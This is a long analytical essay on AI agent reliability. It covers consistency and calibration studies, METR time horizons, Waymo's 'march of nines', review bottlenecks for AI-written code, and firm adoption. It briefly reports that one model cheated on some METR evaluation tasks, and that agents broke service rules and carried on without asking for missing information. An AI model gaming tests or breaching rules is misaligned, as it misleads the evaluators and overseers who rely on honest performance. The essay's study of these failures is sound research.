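| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Success when tools fail; when data formats change; when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; a score that combines the two |
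| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Share of tasks with no broken rules; severity of the breaches |

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers ran each task five times and scored it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of tries that succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time, because its user knows what to expect. Four successes in five tries score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04.

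An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. That requires discrimination, which is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. This agent would score 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The informed user in Gans's model, who relies on the tool only where it works, would need an agent with good discrimination.

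### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers reworded each request five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used another AI model to check whether the agent had broken any rules.

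Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and recent models broke far fewer rules. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Models still commit serious breaches too often to handle other people's money unattended. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a June 2026 essay in Arachne Mag, cites figures from the paper's appendix showing that GPT-5.5 committed a medium- or high-severity breach on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%.

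Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents often failed tasks they could solve on another try, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On open-ended work, then, models' overall confidence now roughly matches how often they are right, but it is still a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Most models handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but some still did worse when a customer reworded the same request.

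The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and relies on an AI judge that could make mistakes. The τ-bench set is small because an earlier review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When the researchers dropped those tasks, the agents' accuracy and calibration both improved, since an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Some of the unreliability measured on benchmarks therefore comes from errors in the benchmarks themselves.

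The consistency score can also fall when an agent improves. Suppose an old agent always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 60, so its consistency is a perfect 1. A new agent always solves 70, including those 40, and solves each of the remaining 30 on three tries out of five. It is at least as good at every task, but its consistency is only 0.71. A firm would much prefer the new agent, because it can count on it for 30 more tasks. So flat consistency doesn't necessarily mean that progress has stalled. Flat discrimination is more worrying, because the firm has to know which 70 tasks to hand over.

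Benchmarks that report pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes on all k tries, come closer to measuring what a firm can count on. Arachne Mag gives leading scores as of June 2026. On a banking version of τ-bench, where agents search 698 documents for the right policy, GPT-5.5 succeeded 37% of the time on a single try and 21% of the time on all four of four tries. If each try had an independent 37% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%, so the model was dependable on some tasks and almost always failed on many others. On TaxBench, which uses real clients' tax questions, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 78% on one try and 29% on five out of five, which is also what independent tries at 78% would give. Either the model could make errors on almost any tax question, so an accountant would have to check every answer, or the benchmark's makers calculated the 29% from the 78% instead of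 measuring it.

### How far the stricter standard lags

METR's time horizons cover more models and a longer period. METR gives each model about 230 software tasks, with several tries at each, and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the formula for reading a horizon at any success rate p from that curve:

horizon at p = horizon at 50% × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

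Here β is the steepness of the curve. At 80% the bracket equals a quarter, and a shallow curve turns that into a large drop in the horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that quotes METR's data file as of October 2026, lists both horizons for recent models. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, and are based on an older set of tasks. The last column shows how long horizons would take to grow from the shorter value to the longer one if they doubled every 129 days, METR's estimate as of October 2026. Faisal reports a faster doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update, which would shorten each lag by about a seventh.

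| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 | 11 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 14 months |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 | 11 months |
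| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 11 months |

On these figures, if a model completes a task half the time today, models will complete it four times out of five in about a year. The dates of past models offer a rough check. OpenAI's o3 reached 92 minutes at 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90 minutes at 80% ten months later. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours at 80% in April 2026, five to eight months after the best 50% horizon passed that length between August and November 2025.

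The ratio was about the same for Mythos Preview as for GPT-5, so the 80% standard has neither caught up nor fallen further behind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the two trends as very similar, and METR expects stricter standards to show similar trends.

A few odd results can change the lag considerably. METR's curve is sensitive to failures on very short tasks. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. That alone would cut the lag from 14 months to about 9. The horizons also depend on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take humans. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these estimates could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,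 but that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that stretched every task equally would also leave the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons unchanged, so it would affect the lag much less than the horizons themselves.

Converting a ratio into months also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizons passed through some of that easy stretch in 2025, which may have inflated their growth. However, Mythos Preview's later jump to 3.1 hours shows no sign of a slowdown.

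By mid-2026, these measurements were also nearing their upper limit. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The figure was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal, the figures for how long these tasks take people are mostly estimates.

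### Why nobody knows the 99.9% horizon

A firm that wants to run an agent with nobody checking may need a success rate much higher than 80%. METR's formula gives time horizons at 99.9% too, but they aren't worth using. The horizon is 0.4 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6, which is shorter than METR's shortest task, and 12 seconds for Mythos Preview. These estimates differ by a factor of thirty, even though the two models' 50% horizons differ by less than half. A small difference in the steepness of the curves makes a very large difference at such high success rates.

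By the same formula, AI would take roughly four to six years to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99.9% of the time, assuming a 129-day doubling time and the ratios in the table. But METR also tried a curve on which a model always fails at least 0.5% of the time, even at trivial tasks, and it predicted unseen results about as well as the standard curve. If that curve is right, models will never reach a 99.9% success rate, however short the task. METR based the 0.5% loosely on research showing that people fail at trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one in 100, so a single careful person may not reach 99.9% either.

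Better data would be hard to collect. METR does not publish even a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken ones could spoil the result. A single curve also hides differences between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed, and used it only for those, could already have had high reliability on work of that length.

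Agents lag further on real work. Naam calculates from company data that their horizons at 80% success are about 16 minutes on tasks that staff give them at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. His benchmark-based estimates are 33 to 41 times longer. At a 129-day doubling time, closing that gap would take nearly two years, about twice the lag between 50% and 80% success. Some of the gap may come from his method, which infers horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

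### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis, unlike AI agents, have been around long enough to show how many years the last few nines of reliability take. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. Andrej Karpathy, who later ran the AI team behind Tesla's Autopilot, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had taken a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and had thought the technology was nearly ready. The project, by then a company called Waymo, first let the general public ride with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, and only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

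Karpathy calls the years between a demonstration and a reliable product a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and in his experience each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. METR's curve happens to follow nearly the same pattern, since raising the required success rate from 90% to 99% shortens the tasks AI can complete by almost the same factor as raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

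Waymo then had to get permission and build a fleet. California's regulators let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, and it opened the service there to everyone in June 2024. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. By February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 a week, in six metropolitan areas. The same software can drive one car or a thousand around San Francisco, so this eightfold rise in less than two years probably came more from adding cars, depots and permits than from fixing errors.

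By this count, Waymo spent about eleven years mainly on reducing errors and the next five or so mainly on expansion. The two phases overlap, because the need to avoid errors also limits how Waymo expands. It maps each new area in detail and tests there with staff on board before opening service. It did not offer the public rides on freeways until November 2025, and remote staff still give guidance when cars get stuck. In December 2025 it recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some had driven past stopped school buses. California suspended the permits of a rival, Cruise, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service about a year later.

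By Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles, up to September 2025, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. A peer-reviewed journal published an earlier version of the analysis. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers.

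Electric motors were reliable long before factories were ready for them, whereas self-driving taxis first had to make fewer errors, which took longer than putting the complements in place. The eleven years taxis took is still a poor forecast for office work. Many office tasks can tolerate more errors, because a firm can often reverse a wrong payment, while a wrong turn can kill someone. But office errors may be harder to learn from. Crashes are obvious, so Waymo had a clear record of its worst mistakes, while a misread invoice may never be noticed.

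### Will reliability keep up with capability?

An essay in Arachne Mag predicts that AI will stay unreliable for a long time. Benchmark accuracy has tended to rise by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, and the essay argues that limits on money and electricity will probably prevent many more such increases. Reinforcement learning may also help less in most office work, where users disagree about what a good answer is and a business may change its methods before a model has finished training on them.

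Some of the essay's evidence bears more on whether models can do a task at all than on whether they do it consistently. Several of its ten benchmarks report one success rate on very hard tasks, including one on which the leading model scored 3%. Accuracy charts can also understate progress, because going from 90% to 99% looks like a small improvement but removes nine errors in ten. The essay also warned that the American government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 might lead to restrictions that kept most firms from using new models, but by the autumn Hong was testing its successor, Fable 5.2.

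Other findings do support the essay. Besides the weak consistency and discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues found, Arachne Mag cites a benchmark that removes information an agent needs and tests whether it will ask for it. Models succeeded at least once in three tries on 75 to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but on only 4 to 24% when some was missing. Even a capable agent is hard to leave unsupervised if it carries on when it should stop and ask.

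METR's results are the best evidence that reliability follows capability after a short delay, because the 80% horizon has kept pace with the 50% horizon. The improvements in calibration and rule-breaking fit this, and suggest that developers make progress on the kinds of reliability they train for. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers' agents were taking on harder tasks and succeeding more often. Even judgement has improved somewhat. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar, though METR still could not use any of Opus 5.5's designs.

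Most of this favourable evidence comes from software, where a program can check the answer, and most of the unfavourable evidence comes from open-ended tasks and real workplaces. Reliability may therefore follow capability closely in checkable work but lag behind it elsewhere. Tracking how fast horizons grow on tasks from companies' own staff would help settle this. OpenAI's horizon of 16 minutes would reach an eight-hour day in about 21 months if it doubled every 129 days, but would take nearly five years if it doubled once a year. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict, but four months is a short time to judge a trend.

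## How much of AI's time saving is lost to checking?

Benchmarks measure how often an AI succeeds when it works alone. At work, somebody usually checks the result before using it, which takes time. Frey cites support workers who got faster with AI and programmers who got slower, and the studies behind both examples included that checking time when measuring output.

### Faster support, slower programming

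In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers who got an AI assistant at different times, so they could compare workers who had it with those still waiting. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. The most skilled workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. The better-known figure of 14% comes from an earlier draft, in which novices and less skilled workers resolved 34% more issues an hour and experienced workers gained very little.

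Checking is quick in customer support, because a worker can read a suggested reply in seconds and the customer soon complains if it doesn't help. The economists also found signs that the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, so novices who sent a suggestion unchanged were probably often sending a better reply than they would have written. Experts had less to gain, and some may have accepted replies worse than their own.

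Support workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba gave similar opinions after a field experiment there. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that 77% of those surveyed agreed that the AI's suggestions made them faster, and 64% agreed that the suggestions were good. These opinions may be wrong, though, since programmers' opinions about AI have been a poor guide to its effect.

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it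 by 20%.

METR also timed the checking directly from recordings of the programmers' screens. When the programmers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A job that took 100 minutes by hand took about 119 with AI, including about 11 minutes of checking. Without any checking, the job would still have taken about 108 minutes, so checking can't explain the whole slowdown. But errors also wasted time in other ways. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so many of their prompts produced nothing they could keep.

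The slowdown was worse on tasks the programmers knew well. This fits the delegation rule, since someone who already knows the fix can make it almost as quickly as they can explain it. Many of the programmers also said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how the project worked.

### Has the slowdown reversed?

AI probably saves programmers time now, but no trial has shown how much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten programmers from its first trial and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

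METR reported "a speedup of -18%" for the original group. A negative number here means less time, so the sign has flipped since the earlier estimate, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) therefore concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, misreads this notation and describes the group's estimate as essentially unchanged.

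The second trial almost certainly understates the gain. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some jobs they didn't want to do by hand. If a programmer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves eight hours on each of five jobs and nothing on the rest, AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 60. But if the programmer keeps the five jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

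*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in the jobs that remained. AI cut the time by about 6% overall, and by 12% on jobs that the programmers had expected it to shorten a lot. They presumably expected even larger savings on the missing jobs.

Other ways of measuring give much larger but less reliable estimates. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. People may use AI to build things they would not have bothered to build by hand, such as an interactive dashboard for a small set of data. METR's own staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged AI in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings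 from coding agents* (2026) compared the time seven staff members spent on tasks with an AI's estimate of how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher treats as a soft upper limit.

In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because no group worked without AI, the pilot can't show how much time either model saved. It also involved very little checking, since participants could tell whether a program had become faster by timing it. Even so, a 1.8-fold speedup between two models makes it hard to believe that a slowdown measured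 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet still holds for most programming.

### Twice the code, the same amount of careful reading

Both trials measured the time of the person using the AI. In most companies a colleague also has to read the code, and the best record of the effect on that colleague comes from a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the main code.

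In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the median request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and reached about 1.5 times the old level as they used AI more. Much of the remaining growth occurred across all the developers at once in early 2026. Some of that may also have come from AI, so the researchers estimate that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times the old level. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains of roughly 14% and 18%,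 and the larger was not statistically significant.

Human review at the company did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without commenting about doubled. Together, these figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests went through with no human review.

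So the company kept the time it saved on writing by checking less. When people did review AI-written code, it took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge than other code by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. If the company had kept its old standard of review, it would have needed many more reviewers or had a growing queue of code waiting for review.

The company's records suggest that no disaster followed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss unnoticed defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. By contrast, May 2026 figures for 22,000 developers from Faros, a company that sells tools for tracking engineering teams, showed review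 time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all growing several times faster than output, according to *Vibe Coding*. Faros has a commercial interest in such problems, and without a comparison group its figures can't show that AI caused them, but it did count incidents, which He and colleagues could not.

Open-source projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

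*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of reviewers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. But 89% also said they checked whether AI comments on the code they were reviewing were valid, so some of the time that AI review saves is spent checking its comments.

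### Does more code mean more finished software?

He and colleagues counted pull requests, which are a step towards a product. Two larger studies also looked at the final output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. In the table, a commit is a saved change to the code, and a release is a version that a project publishes for people to use.

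| Study | What it compares | Rise in code | Rise in finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Developers at one company, before and after starting to use AI | 1.5 to 2.09 times as many pull requests | No figure |
| Chen and Stratton | Firms that adopted AI agents earlier and later | 23% more pull requests | No clear rise, and at most 12% more completed tasks |
| Demirer and colleagues | AI users and similar developers a year earlier | 180% more commits | 30% more releases |

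Chen and Stratton have the best evidence of a review bottleneck because they observed the reviews as well as the results. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. A lack of useful things to build would not by itself have made reviews slower. Their upper estimate is that only about half of the rise in pull requests turned into finished tasks. They also found no sign that the tasks had grown, which could have hidden a gain.

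The gap that Demirer and colleagues found is wider, but it is harder to blame on checking. Part of it arises because the 180% rise in commits includes those by agents that work on their own, while the 30% rise in releases leaves out whatever those agents contributed, which the researchers couldn't isolate. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%. Some projects also release on a fixed schedule, so one that publishes monthly will put out twelve versions a year however much code goes into each. And between writing code and publishing it, people decide what to build, test it and fit the pieces together, so review is only one of the steps that could hold a release back.

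AI's gains would shrink somewhat even if nobody checked anything, because the rest of the job stays slow. In July, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold rise in code per contributor at Anthropic would mean for the company's researchers. If coding took a third of a researcher's time before AI, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, then by METR's formula the researcher produces 8^(1/3), or 2, times as much. At an elasticity of 0.5, the researcher produces about 1.9 times as much. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work at each later stage, but they fitted a simple model to data on autocomplete alone. Their figure also covers all the human work at those stages, not just checking.

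App use after release points to a cause other than checking. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. These apps had already passed whatever review their makers gave them, so a shortage of reviewers can't explain why hardly anyone used them. Either many weren't much good or people had no time to find them, and Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data.

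The same thing happened with books. The three economists cite research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Self-published authors need nobody's approval, so readers do the checking, and no count of the author's time includes it.

### Who loses the most to checking

Who gains from AI seems to depend on who can judge its work. Novices gained most in customer support, but in programming, *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) found gains among experienced developers and no significant benefit for those early in their careers. A plausible reason is that a novice can tell whether a reply sounds helpful but not whether code will fail under load. However, He and colleagues found similar gains at every level of seniority in a company where AI also reviewed most of the code.

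The age of the project also matters. At that company, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The projects in METR's first trial averaged ten years old and more than a million lines. In old code, a change can break a distant part of the program, so a reviewer has to know much more to approve it. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of age from that of technology.

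Evidence this detailed is hard to get outside software, because few other trades log every draft, review and correction. Demirer and colleagues note that studies of AI in law, consulting, writing and customer support mostly report gains of 15 to 50%, largely with early tools. Those gains are on individual tasks, and in software such gains shrank the most on the way to a finished product. They also cite a field experiment in which knowledge workers performed worse when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities.

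Law, medicine and accounting probably lose more of AI's time saving to checking than software does. A software company can run automatic tests before merging a change and can often undo a bad one quickly, which let one firm leave about a third of its pull requests without human review. A false citation in a court filing or a wrong figure in signed accounts is much harder to undo, so careful lawyers and auditors will spend much of the time AI saves them on checking. They should keep most of the saving on routine letters and summaries of documents they already know, where errors are easy to spot.

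## Are firms held back by errors or by slow reorganisation?

Checking AI output reduces the gains of firms that use AI heavily, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. Either errors or slow reorganisation could explain this. A manager may catch a tool making things up and limit it to first drafts, or may trust the tool but never change how the office works. The best-known figures on AI use do little to distinguish these causes, because they measure how many users there are but not how much each one uses AI.

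### How many firms use AI, and how much?

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. Until autumn 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and 10% said yes that September, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. In November the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to 17.3%. It stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December about a quarter of businesses used AI, according to Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

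Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in late 2025, when the Census figure was 18%. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), 78% of American executives surveyed in the same months said their firms used some form of AI. The Census figure counts every firm equally, and it rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The executives could also count older technologies, such as robotics and image processing, as AI.

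Even a precise count of the firms using AI would show little about how much they use it. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to word a notice counts the same as a bank that has handed most customer queries to AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found from the Census survey that 57% of the firms using AI used it in no more than three business functions, such as marketing or IT. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

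*Firm Data on AI* is a survey of nearly 6,000 executives. In its revised version, 89% of the executives reported no effect on labour productivity over three years, and the average gain was 0.29%. About 28% of the executives never used AI themselves, 41% used it for up to an hour a week, and 7% used it for more than five hours.

American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for only about 1.8 hours a week. If an hour with AI does the work of an hour and a half without it, an employee saves 0.9 hours, or about 2% of a 40-hour week. Few executives would notice such a small gain in sales per employee, even if the AI never made a mistake. However, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives and found gains that differed by sector.

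### Compared with motors and computers

Few earlier technologies reached as many workers as quickly as generative AI. The table combines Allen's figure for generative AI with historical figures, several of which Goldschlag collected.

| Technology | Starting point | Years later | How far it had spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | First American factory motor, 1883 | 16 | Less than 5% of the power driving factory machines |
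| Industrial robots | First installation, 1961 | 60 | 12% of American manufacturing plants |
| Computers at work | IBM's first personal computer, 1981 | 3 | 25% of employed adults |
| Computers at work | IBM's first personal computer, 1981 | 16 | 50% of employed adults |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 3 | 41% of workers |

The rows measure different things, which makes AI look further along. The figure for motors is their share of all the power that factories used, while the figure for AI counts anyone who uses it for work at all. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of working time spent using it. Based on the employees' figure of 1.8 hours a week, that share was about 4.5% after three years, roughly the share of factory power that motors had after sixteen.

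AI is also ahead of electricity in depth of use, but by much less than the number of users suggests. It was easier to start using, because a factory owner had to buy a motor and wire the building, while a worker needs only a browser. Fast early use therefore shows mainly that AI is easy to try. The slow part of electrification came later, when owners had to decide whether to rebuild their factories.

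### What people blame

In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, unreliability is the most common concern about AI, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The unreliability category covers invented citations as well as checking that takes up the time AI saved. Nearly half of the lawyers interviewed had experienced AI's errors themselves.

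The interviews are weak evidence about what holds firms back. Anthropic asked people how AI might develop in ways that went against their values, not why they didn't use it more. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and worry about jobs better predicted a negative view of AI overall. Everyone in the sample still had a Claude account, and most had found the tool useful enough to keep, so the interviews largely missed people who had given up on AI because of its mistakes.

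Managers and their advisers more often blame the organisation than AI's errors. Maria Basso, who works on AI adoption at the World Economic Forum, said that the technology was already mature enough for many uses and that the problem was more with leadership, people and processes. Marsh, a risk consultancy, surveyed more than 4,500 personnel and risk managers, and 40% of them named investing in AI without training staff as a top worry. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) ranks a lack of AI skills as the biggest barrier to integrating the technology. But Marsh asked about staff-related risks, and both companies sell advice on reorganising firms, so their findings lean towards organisational problems.

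When the Census Bureau asked firms that didn't use AI for their reasons in 2023–24, the most common answer was that AI did not apply to their business (Bonney and others, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, 2024). In an Office for National Statistics survey about 2023, British firms cited difficulty in finding uses for AI more often than cost or skills. A roofer who says AI doesn't apply may be right, but an accountant who says so may have tried a weak model once and given up on AI, or may never have worked out which steps to hand over. The answer could therefore reflect either errors or slow reorganisation. Both surveys also predate the agents of 2025 and 2026.

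Several companies in the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey said operating costs limited their use of AI, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026). A firm could have this problem even with a reliable model and a well-designed process.

### What engineers do about errors

The clearest evidence that errors hold firms back comes from people who build AI agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in use or on trial with real users. When asked for their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, which included reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance.

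The teams coped by limiting how long agents ran without human intervention. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Short runs make sense because small error rates compound over many steps. But teams also limited the steps because responses were slow and the problems were difficult, so errors don't explain every limit.

Other precautions limited the harm from mistakes. One team let its agent report faults in a live system but not change it, and engineers decided how to respond. About half of the agents served the company's own employees, who could spot an error before a customer did. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan its own. About 74% of the teams that answered relied on people to judge the agent's output. Programming was a rare case where automatic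 tests could do this. A team whose agent helped obtain insurance approvals found out about some errors only when an insurer refused to pay or a patient's approval came late.

Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own professional networks and studied mostly agents that had been put into use. They collected the answers between April and November 2025, so the ten-step limit has probably loosened since. Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, used AI models to analyse 138 conference talks by practitioners and found more varied problems. Early agents were unstable, and errors damaged users' confidence, but teams also struggled to connect agents to existing software, and several projects failed because they did not meet a business need.

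These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they come from people at different stages of adopting AI. A firm with no AI has to find a use for it, a firm that has given every employee a chatbot has to train people and change routines, and a firm that wants to let an agent act alone has to worry about the agent's mistakes. If this is right, errors limit how far the most advanced users can go, but matter less to whether an ordinary firm starts using AI.

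### How to tell the causes apart

The problems people blame are a poor guide to what would help them, so it is better to look at what they do. The two explanations, errors and slow reorganisation, lead to different predictions.

| What to look at | If errors are the main obstacle | If slow reorganisation is |
|---|---|---|
| Use after a much better model appears | Jumps within months | Hardly changes |
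| Which work goes to AI first | Work that is quick to check | Work whose routines are easy to change |
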